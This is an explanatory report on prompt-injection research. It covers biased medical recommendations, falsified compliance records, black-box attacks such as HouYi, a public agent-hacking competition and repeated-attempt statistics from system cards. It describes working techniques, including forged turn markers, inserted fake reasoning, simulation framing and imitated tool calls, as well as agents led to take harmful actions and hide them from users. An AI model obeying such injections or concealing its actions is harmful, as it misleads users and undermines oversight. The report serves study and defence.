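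To test for biased judgement, the researchers asked the model which blood-pressure treatment each patient should have. The injection told the model to favour two named drugs, including nifedipine, while presenting the choice as neutral. Without the injection, no answer recommended nifedipine. When the injection looked like a hospital style guide in the middle of the letter, 35 of 50 answers recommended nifedipine. When it included forged versions of the markers that separate turns in a conversation, all 50 did. Nifedipine is a real treatment for high blood pressure, so a single recommendation would not look wrong, and the bias appears only when the answers are compared with those given without the injection. People who hide text in academic papers, CVs and search results are usually trying to produce the same kind of bias.

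Of the 50 answers to the style-guide version, 30 revealed the injection by citing an institutional prescribing note as the reason for the choice. None of the answers to the forged-marker version mentioned any instruction, and an automated judge that read only the answers flagged none of them.

Two physicians also checked a sample of 234 answers from the experiment, using the same description of possible manipulations as the automated judge. They flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. For the drug recommendations based on images, they flagged on average 87% of the answers to the style-guide version and 74% of those to the forged-marker version. The physicians never saw the original letters or images, so a doctor who knew the patient might notice more. But people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole letter.

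### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

Ordinary software often crashes or prints something obviously wrong when it fails, but a prompt injection can make a language model give a false answer with the same grammar, tone and layout as a correct one. A user who does not know the answer has little else to judge it by, and no output from a run without the injection to compare it with.

Yang and colleagues noticed that attacked models also produced plausible justifications for their false conclusions, making the errors hard for non-experts to identify. For example, output advising against vaccination might cite a patient's weak immune system or severe chronic illness. These reasons may be sound for certain patients, and they also appeared in some answers produced without an attack, so a reader cannot treat them as a sign of one. Omissions are even harder to notice, because every remaining sentence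 may be true.

A second model is not necessarily better at detecting malicious answers. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would normally do much better, so GPT-4 may have labeled nearly all the malicious answers clean. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result does not show how much current models can detect.

### Compliance documents

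Companies have begun using language models to turn suppliers' paperwork into safety summaries, inspection reports and customs records, which other software may then read. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested injections in six such tasks on five models. It compared instructions hidden in the source document with instructions added to the end of the prompt.

Attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 runs. The success rate was 57.0% for injections in the document and 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that models may give more weight to text close to where they begin to answer.

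Success depended more on the type of corruption than on the type of document. Instructions to falsify information succeeded in 74% to 97% of runs, depending on the task. Instructions to omit information succeeded in 78% of quality-control reports but only 27% of maintenance orders. Other injections were designed to override the original task, break the required format or reveal confidential information.

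Differences between models were even larger. The three small open-weight models averaged between 83.8% and 89.7%, GPT-4o averaged 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model averaged 10.7%. The paper calls this last model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another. Either would be much newer than the other four, which date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the developer's methods from the effects of the model's age and size.

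The Claude model followed none of the override instructions and only 5% of those asking for an omission, but 45% of the falsification attempts worked on it, and all of them worked on GPT-4o. The researchers think falsification works better because an order to abandon the task looks suspicious, while a note saying that a figure needs correcting looks like normal paperwork.

In one purchasing task, the Claude model received an injection meant to change a quoted price to one cent. It kept the true price of $11,040 and added a warning about the attempt. In another run, it warned about a suspicious section of a document but included the confidential reference number in the warning.

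The researchers used software to search each output for known signs that the attack had worked. This makes scoring consistent, but they did not check whether the 150 clean outputs were correct. The success rates therefore measure how often the injected change appeared, but not how much the attacks reduced the documents' accuracy.

### False statements without commands

The model is supposed to take facts, but not instructions, from a supplier's document. An attacker could therefore put a false figure in the document without adding any instruction. If the model copies the figure, it has done what the user asked with bad information. This is not prompt injection, because the model has not followed an instruction from the attacker. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still make the same mistake.

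Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this problem in more than ten million trials on 12 open-weight models. In one of their examples, the question is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator returns 137 instead of the correct answer, 127. The input contains no instruction to use the calculator's answer, so the model can accept it, reject it or work out the sum itself.

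The researchers compared each model's answers with and without a supplied number. Models solved one group of problems 76.3% of the time unaided, but only 22.4% of the time when shown a wrong answer close to the right one. On the hardest problems, the same kind of wrong answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. Models were also more likely to accept a mistake they tended to make themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time.

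Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* × exp(*φ*(*y*))

Here *q*(*y*) is the probability the model gave to answer *y* before seeing the number, and *p*(*y*) is the probability afterwards. The weight *w* measures how much the original probability still counts, and *φ* measures how strongly the new information favors the answer it proposes. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, would give *w* = 1.

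Suppose a model initially rates 127 as 20 times as likely as 137, and the calculator's report gives 137 a push of 3. With *w* = 1, the two answers become about equally likely. With *w* = 0.4, the 20-to-1 advantage shrinks to about 3.3 to 1 before the push applies, and 137 becomes about six times as likely as 127. In the arithmetic tests, *w* was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the number came from the user and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. The models therefore gave less weight to their initial answer when the conflicting number came from a tool.

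When the researchers attributed the same wrong number to an unrelated problem, the acceptance rate in one Llama model fell from 85.7% to 33.1%, so the model was not simply copying any number in the input. Models also accepted a wrong number more often when the user said it came from a calculator than when the user offered it as a belief. Because a model has only the text to go on, anyone who can write that text can claim the more persuasive source.

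The clearest results come from logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each model judged proposed solutions and, in separate trials, tried to solve the puzzles with those solutions supplied. When allowed to show their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. Yet when solving the puzzles, the models used 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected as judges. Qwen3-32B rejected all the invalid solutions when judging them but used all of them when solving the puzzles.

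"Believing" is therefore a loose description, since a model can use an answer that it would call wrong if asked. This resembles the gap between detecting an injection and acting on it, but here there is no command to resist. Part of the reason may be that the models rarely checked much while solving a problem. In the science tasks, Gemma-4-31B accepted fewer wrong answers when it worked for longer. The rate fell from 45% in its shortest attempts to 21% in its longest.

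All these tasks were artificial, with answers that software could check exactly, and the study included no closed commercial models. But similar errors occur in medicine. Hauke and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models elaborated on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases.

Some of the earlier experiments probably combine obedience to commands with reliance on false information. The falsification attacks on compliance documents gave the model a false value and told it to use that value, and some of the medical injections included invented research. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to present the same falsehood with and without a command. If the error remained without the command, training the model to ignore injected commands would not remove it. The application would need an independent source for the fact, which is why Watson and colleagues recommend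 checking several sources against each other.

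## Attacks with outside access only, and how far the black-box comparison holds

Most attackers know far less about the systems they attack than the researchers in these experiments did. Specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on trained models, classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks.

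A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. Few real attackers have this knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little more than the interface that any customer uses. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's design but not its weights, the numbers set during training.

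### Fooling an image classifier from outside

An image classifier gives each picture a label. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, altered a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that it looks the same to a person, and a classifier labelled it a yield sign. In mathematical terms, the attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for the smallest change *z* that gives

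O(*x* + *z*) ≠ O(*x*)

where O(*x*) is the label the classifier O gives to *x*.

With white-box access, an attacker can use the weights to calculate how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. An outsider who sees only the label cannot do this, and cannot try every possible image either, since even a 10-by-10 picture in pure black and white has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30.

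Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers whose weights they couldn't see by training a substitute. They sent images to the target classifier, recorded its labels and trained their own model to imitate it. They used the substitute's weights to work out how to alter images so that they would be mislabelled, then sent the altered images to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the attacks on those two needed only 800 queries.

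This method combines learning from the system's answers with transferring an attack from another model, both of which an outsider can do. Some classifiers return a confidence score as well as a label, so the attacker can see whether a change helped even if the label stayed the same. According to NIST, recent methods that rely on queries typically need fewer than 1,000 of them. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an attack on one model and tries it on another. According to NIST, this works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses the boundary in one model often crosses it in another.

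Someone attacking a chatbot can also use both routes. The attacker usually learns more from its replies than from a label, because a refusal or a half-completed request can suggest what to change next.

### HouYi and 36 commercial applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, attacked commercial products from outside, without knowing their system prompts, internal structure or underlying models. All their attacks were direct injections.

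The researchers first tried previously published attacks on ten applications. The attacks succeeded only partially, on two of the ten. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, while others required a fixed format or ran out of time before showing a result. One application, which lists the pros and cons of a decision, first reworded the user's text, which removed features the attacks depended on.

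The researchers then built HouYi, an automated tool that used an application's responses to revise its attacks. They tested it on the original ten applications and 26 more. On each application, it made five attempts at each of five goals, such as revealing the developer's prompt or getting the application to write unrelated code. HouYi succeeded at least once against 31 of the 36 applications, including the one that lists pros and cons. This share of applications is the paper's headline success rate of 86.1%. Of the five applications where HouYi failed, three used models specialised for tasks such as storytelling or customer service, one processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and one combined a language model with a speech model.

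Ten vendors, including Notion, whose software had more than 20 million users, confirmed the findings. An outsider needs such confirmation because a model asked for its hidden prompt may invent one. The developers of Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that HouYi had obtained their real prompt. At Parea, which rewrites users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT, HouYi could run unrelated tasks at the company's expense. Liu, Deng and colleagues estimated that this could cost the company $259.20 a day if an attacker used the service constantly at its maximum rate.

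These products ran on 2023 models, so the 86.1% figure is a poor guide to applications today. The study is still good evidence that seeing the responses helps an attacker, although feedback was not the only difference between the two rounds.

### The competition published in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in indirect injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition in collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers, with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

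The models worked as agents in 41 scenarios. In 18 they used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 they worked on code, and in eight they operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with a harmless request from a user, and the participant could write part of the outside content that the agent read. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of its summary.

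In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in the final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. Participants could read the agent's response and revise their attack before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% succeeded. The published success rates are much lower because they also count attempts that participants never submitted.

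Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final comparison. They made around 12,000 attempts on Opus and found at least one successful attack in 13 of those scenarios (35%), despite the low success rate per attempt.

These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because an attack counted as successful only if the final answer also met certain criteria, such as concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those met the criteria. For Opus, that share was 24%. An attacker who wants to steal a file may not care whether the user finds out afterwards.

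More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, had a correlation of −0.31 with attack success, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on capability.

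The researchers also plotted each model's total successes against the number of attempts. The curves were roughly straight, so participants did not run out of successful attacks. Some curves steepened when participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. But a straight curve does not mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a successful attack with a few words changed could count again.

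The results are for models without their usual external filters, which the organisers asked vendors to turn off. The organisers also turned off the extended reasoning that most of the models could do before answering. The models date from 2025, and many now have successors.

### Which attacks transferred

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a non-reasoning version of Kimi K2. The sample included up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are much higher than the competition's success rates because every attack in the sample had already worked at least once.

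Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken:

| Attacks that had broken | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

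Attacks did not always work again on the model they had first broken, though repeat attempts on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. Attacks that had broken Opus therefore often worked about as reliably on another company's model as repeated attacks do on their original target.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on the most robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker ones. If models generally judge a text's role by its style, as Ye and colleagues found, that would be one such weakness they share. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a similar explanation for attacks that worked across many models and scenarios.

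The choice of scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Only 44 attacks in the sample had broken Opus, and they came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had broken it. If those scenarios were easier to attack on any model, that would also help the same attacks succeed on other models. A fairer comparison would rerun attacks from different source models within the same scenarios.

The researchers also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a template like this does not need to study each new target from scratch.

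In earlier Gray Swan competitions, 15% to 50% of attacks also worked across different models, according to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Gray Swan (2025) describes a month-long challenge in March and April 2025 in which 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. That rate, about 3.4%, is close to the later competition's 3.2%, but the models were different and the earlier challenge did not require attackers to conceal what they had done.

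Gray Swan has continued the series, with rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, which are models together with the software that runs them in real products.

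Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, has been trained on attacks from these contests. When Gray Swan tested Reflection's model for indirect injection, it used a version of Shade that had been trained against Claude models. Reflection therefore advises caution in using the results to compare models, because the test partly measures how well attacks on Claude transfer to other models.

### How far injections resemble black-box attacks

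The comparison with black-box attacks works well for access, because Goodside, the HouYi researchers and the competition's participants all succeeded without seeing a model's weights. The HouYi researchers and the participants also improved their attacks by trial and error, as Papernot and colleagues did with their queries. Many attacks also transferred between models.

The inputs are less alike. A person still sees a stop sign in the altered image, and the changed pixels mean nothing to them, whereas an injection is usually a readable instruction. Attackers often hide this text from users, but it can still change the model's input substantially.

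This matters for defence because researchers can measure how much an image has changed. NIST describes randomised smoothing, a technique that can guarantee that a classifier's label for certain images will stay the same under any change below a given size. A similar guarantee would be of little use for emails, because a request to forward an invoice to the company's accountant and a request to forward it to a thief may differ only in the address.

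Many indirect attackers also lack the feedback that black-box attacks often rely on. Someone who emails an instruction to a stranger's assistant does not normally see the summary it produces. The attacker may learn that the attack worked if stolen data arrives, but if it fails, they learn almost nothing about why.

| Attacker | Model's weights | Rest of the model's input | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
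| White-box researcher | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Papernot and colleagues | Hidden | Nothing else to see | Labels only |
| HouYi | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Participants in the 2026 competition | Hidden | Whole conversation so far | Visible |
| Sender of a hostile email | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden |

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can practise on their own account with the same product, then send the attack to someone else. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user made a particular detailed request about their emails. An attacker could not choose the user's request, so the success rate in practice might be much lower.

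Reflection's report gives some idea of how an attack performs if nobody revises it. The company placed a fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in content that agents had to read. With no defensive instructions, success rates per attempt on one set of tests ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. The message came from a public benchmark, so some developers may have trained their models to resist it.

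The competition's participants knew much more than the sender of a hostile email usually does. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. They had black-box access to the model but partial knowledge of the application around it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The term is reasonable as a warning against reading the rates as real-world frequencies, but the bound is not strict, because the requirement to conceal the attack lowered the rates and more skilled attackers might have done better.

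Attackers can also carry out prompt injection with white-box access. They can use the model's weights to search for text that makes the desired output more likely, much as an attacker with a classifier's weights can calculate which pixels to change. Text found this way may be unreadable. Dziemian and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Labunets and colleagues, who optimised injections against closed models through the service vendors offer for customising them, a form of partial access. These methods are compatible with the claim that an attacker needs no view of the model's internals, but they mean that tests using only handwritten attacks may miss other attacks that work.

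### Systems that nobody can see into

"Black box" is also used more broadly to mean a system whose workings people cannot understand. A language model can be a black box in this sense even to its developer, who has all the weights but may be unable to explain why the model followed instructions in a particular email. White-box access provides the numbers inside the model, but researchers need methods such as Ye and colleagues' probes to interpret them.

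"Black box" can refer to an attacker's lack of access, which limits what the attacker can do, or to a developer's lack of understanding, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and to know whether a change has removed it. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both describe something hidden. Even if researchers could explain every decision a model made, an outsider might still be able to attack it through an ordinary chat window.

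Users face a more basic problem: they may not know that anything went wrong. Most agents keep a record of the tools they used, which could reveal a harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are often too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Developers also usually withhold the model's full written reasoning. In the email scenario, the tool record would show that the agent had marked the deadline message as read, but not why.

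### Comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* instead calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. In December 2025, Fortune quoted the company comparing it to "scams and social engineering on the web". OpenAI's 2026 article says early attacks often gave agents direct orders, while the most effective real-world attacks increasingly use misleading context to make a request seem legitimate.

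The black-box comparison leaves out persuasion. An attacker can claim authority, invent a reason or threaten a penalty in an injection, but not through small changes to a stop sign. In the competition, two of the three strategies with the highest success rates were of this kind. Attacks that told the agent to stop thinking critically succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, and those that offered rewards or threatened punishments succeeded in 4.0%. Neither rate is far above the overall 3.2%, though, and participants did not use the strategies equally often or against the same models.

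The top strategy, at 4.3%, was to insert fake reasoning in the hope that the agent would treat it as its own. In the transfer tests, the three most successful strategies were supplying a ready-made tool call, imitating the formatting that separates parts of the input, and forging messages from the user or the assistant. Each worked about 30% of the time. People also fall for forged messages, but they do not normally mistake text in an email for their own thoughts. The social-engineering comparison therefore leaves out the role confusion that several of the best attacks seem to have exploited.

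The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison misleading. The comparison also suits OpenAI, because it makes a flaw in the company's products sound like a familiar hazard of using the internet. Scams also spread somewhat differently, because employees differ in what they know and whom they trust, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same weaknesses.

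OpenAI concludes that systems should limit the damage a successful attack can do, which holds however close the comparison is. It gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so other software limits how much the worker can refund. The same limit would reduce the damage if the worker were an AI agent, whether the attacker used a convincing story or a forged message.

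## How success rates grow with repeated attempts

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants broke 35% of the scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. When the success rate per attempt is low, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on how many attempts an attacker makes and whether those attempts are independent.

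### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one result has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

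| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is close to *k* × *p* while that product is well below 1, so ten attempts give about ten times the chance of one. After that the growth slows, because more of the extra attempts would come after the attacker had already succeeded. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

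### Low rates and thousands of documents

A company running an assistant may care more about the total number of successful attacks. If the assistant reads *n* documents that contain an injection, the expected number of successes is *n* × *p*.

If a firm's assistant reads 100,000 emails a month and one in 1,000 contains an injection, it reads 100 hostile emails a month. If 0.5% of those injections work, the firm should expect one success every two months, or six a year. The chance of at least one success is 39% in any given month and 99.8% over a year. A person who reads 50 emails a day and receives two hostile ones a year could use the same assistant for decades without a successful attack.

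Only hostile documents count towards *n*. An assistant that searches a firm's own manuals may read thousands of pages without encountering an injection, but we can't assume the same of one that browses the open web.

The expected number of successes is still *n* × *p* when the attempts are not independent, but the chance of at least one success can change a great deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes. If *p* is 0.1%, the expected number of successes is one. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one assistant follows the email's instructions. If all thousand assistants run the same model and always respond identically, there is a 0.1% chance that they all follow the instructions and a 99.9% chance that none of them does. Real assistants fall between these two cases, since models'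 outputs vary from run to run and no two inboxes are the same.

### Published results for repeated attempts

Anthropic publishes success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, the testing reports that developers release with new models. The main figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its public competitions. The version in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which agents write code, use tools or operate a graphical interface. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models, so they are stronger than a typical competition attempt.

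An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. These were the lowest rates of any model in the card. Among models from other companies, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card in November.

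Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) used a smaller version of the benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong". The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | Number of further test | Reported rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
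|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 attempts | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 attempts | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 0.6% | 15 attempts | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 attempts | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 attempts | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 attempts | 20.0% | 37.6% |
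| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 attempts | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 attempts | 63% | 99.2% |

Every reported rate is below the prediction. For the most robust models, rounding could explain much of the gap. A published 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, which gives predictions from 2.2% to 3.7%. The reported 2.0% is just below that range.

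For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also gives the counts, which were five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Starting from 0.07%, the formula predicts 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15, exactly as reported. The match is a little lucky. With only five successes the true rate could easily be half or double the measured one, and Anthropic's headline rates may not weight every run equally. (For Fable 5, the card's rates based on counts are 1.13% and 1.43%, depending on which model answered, and both are well above the headline 0.6%.)

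Rounding cannot explain the results for GPT 5.6 Sol or Opus 4.5. Under the formula, Opus 4.5 has less than a 1% chance of resisting all 100 attempts, but the benchmark figure is 37%.

The rates for Opus 5 also roughly doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. The later benchmark had more attacks and scenarios, and an older model answered some requests. Anthropic found that this use of an older model did not make the Fable models easier to attack on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely cause.

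### Easy and hard scenarios

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same success rate, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a benchmark has two scenarios, and an attack succeeds 9.1% of the time in the easy one and 0.3% of the time in the hard one. The average is 4.7%, the rate reported for Opus 4.5.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
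| Easy scenario | 9.1% | 61.5% | over 99.9% |
| Hard scenario | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| Average of the two | 4.7% | 32.2% | 63.0% |
| Formula with a single rate of 4.7% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

Attempts within each scenario are still independent here, but the average success rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts. By the hundredth attempt, an attack has almost certainly succeeded in the easy scenario, so nearly all further gains in the average come from the hard one, where the chance of success grows slowly.

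The same thing happens for an attacker who doesn't know which scenario they are in. Their first attempt has a 4.7% chance of working. Ten failures make the hard scenario more likely, and the chance that the next attempt works drops to 2.8%. After 100 failures, it is about 0.3%.

These two rates were chosen to resemble the Opus 4.5 results, and many other mixtures would also fit. For any mixture, if attempts within each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only make the average lower than the formula predicts. The effect is small when every scenario has a very low rate, so Fable 5.1 can match the formula even though most of its failures were in one kind of task.

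An attacker who learns from failures can raise the chance that each new attempt succeeds, *p*, as happened in the competition when participants found widely useful templates.

The average can understate or overstate the risk to a deployed agent. If the agent does the task in the easy scenario, an attacker has a 61.5% chance of success within ten attempts, nearly double the average. For an agent doing the task in the hard scenario, the average is about ten times the actual success rate.

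### The adaptive coding test

Anthropic's cards also include a test that counts successes by attempt and by scenario. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then uses Shade, without further training, to attack a new model 200 times in each of the same scenarios.

In July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had shared the 0.56% rate, Shade would have had a 67% chance of breaking each one in 200 attempts and should have broken about 27.

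Successes were even more concentrated in a similar test of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a graphical interface. The success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

The September card has much higher figures for Opus 5 in the coding test, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding and 27 of 40 scenarios broken. The model had not changed, but the September tests were the first to include fallbacks to older models. Anthropic's newest models run with classifiers that check for requests related to cyberattacks or biology, and when a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it. In the coding test, 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8, against which 7.03% of Shade's attempts had succeeded in July.

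In the test of Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 scenarios, but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but even if those requests were independent, zero successes in 369 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. The classifiers had also removed from this set the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, which may have included the strongest injections.

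In that test, all 200 attempts failed in nine scenarios. If every scenario had the same 9.26% success rate per attempt, the chance of all 200 failing in any given scenario would be about four in a billion.

Gray Swan has also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, again with fallbacks, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38. The rate for Opus 5 was about 34 times as high as with the older attacker on the same scenarios. The *p* in the formula depends on the attacker at least as much as on the model.

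A lower success rate per attempt may help little against an attacker with 200 tries. Anthropic repeated the test with probes that check tool results for signs of an injection before the model acts on them. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 fivefold, to 18.21%, but the stronger Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. Against the weaker Shade in July, the probes had reduced the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four.

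### Coding and graphical interfaces

Success rates can differ as much between kinds of work as between scenarios. VentureBeat reported that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

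If every attempt in every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of graphical interfaces used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, then without safeguards the attacker failed in three scenarios on all 200 attempts.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 also succeeded most often in graphical interfaces. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Shade, by contrast, succeeded more often in coding. In September its original version succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of coding attempts and 0.18% of attempts on graphical interfaces. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 9.26% and 0.07%.

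Fallbacks probably explain much of the reversal, since coding tasks trigger the cyberattack classifier far more often than tasks in a graphical interface do. Gray Swan also optimised the attacks separately for each set of scenarios. The Opus 4.6 results do not establish a general rule that coding agents are safe and agents that use graphical interfaces are not.

On graphical interfaces, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better when results are counted by attempt, but Opus 5 did better when they are counted by scenario. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

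### Testing one's own models

Developers benefit from reporting low attack success rates, and these system cards are Anthropic's accounts of its own products. Gray Swan is a separate company, but Dziemian and colleagues include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. However, the September card includes several results that make Anthropic look worse, such as the 90.93% for Opus 5.

Gray Swan discovered that in earlier tests, runs of the Claude 5 models labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. The published success rate for Opus 5 on graphical interfaces without extended reasoning was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the correction in September, although part of the increase may come from fallbacks.

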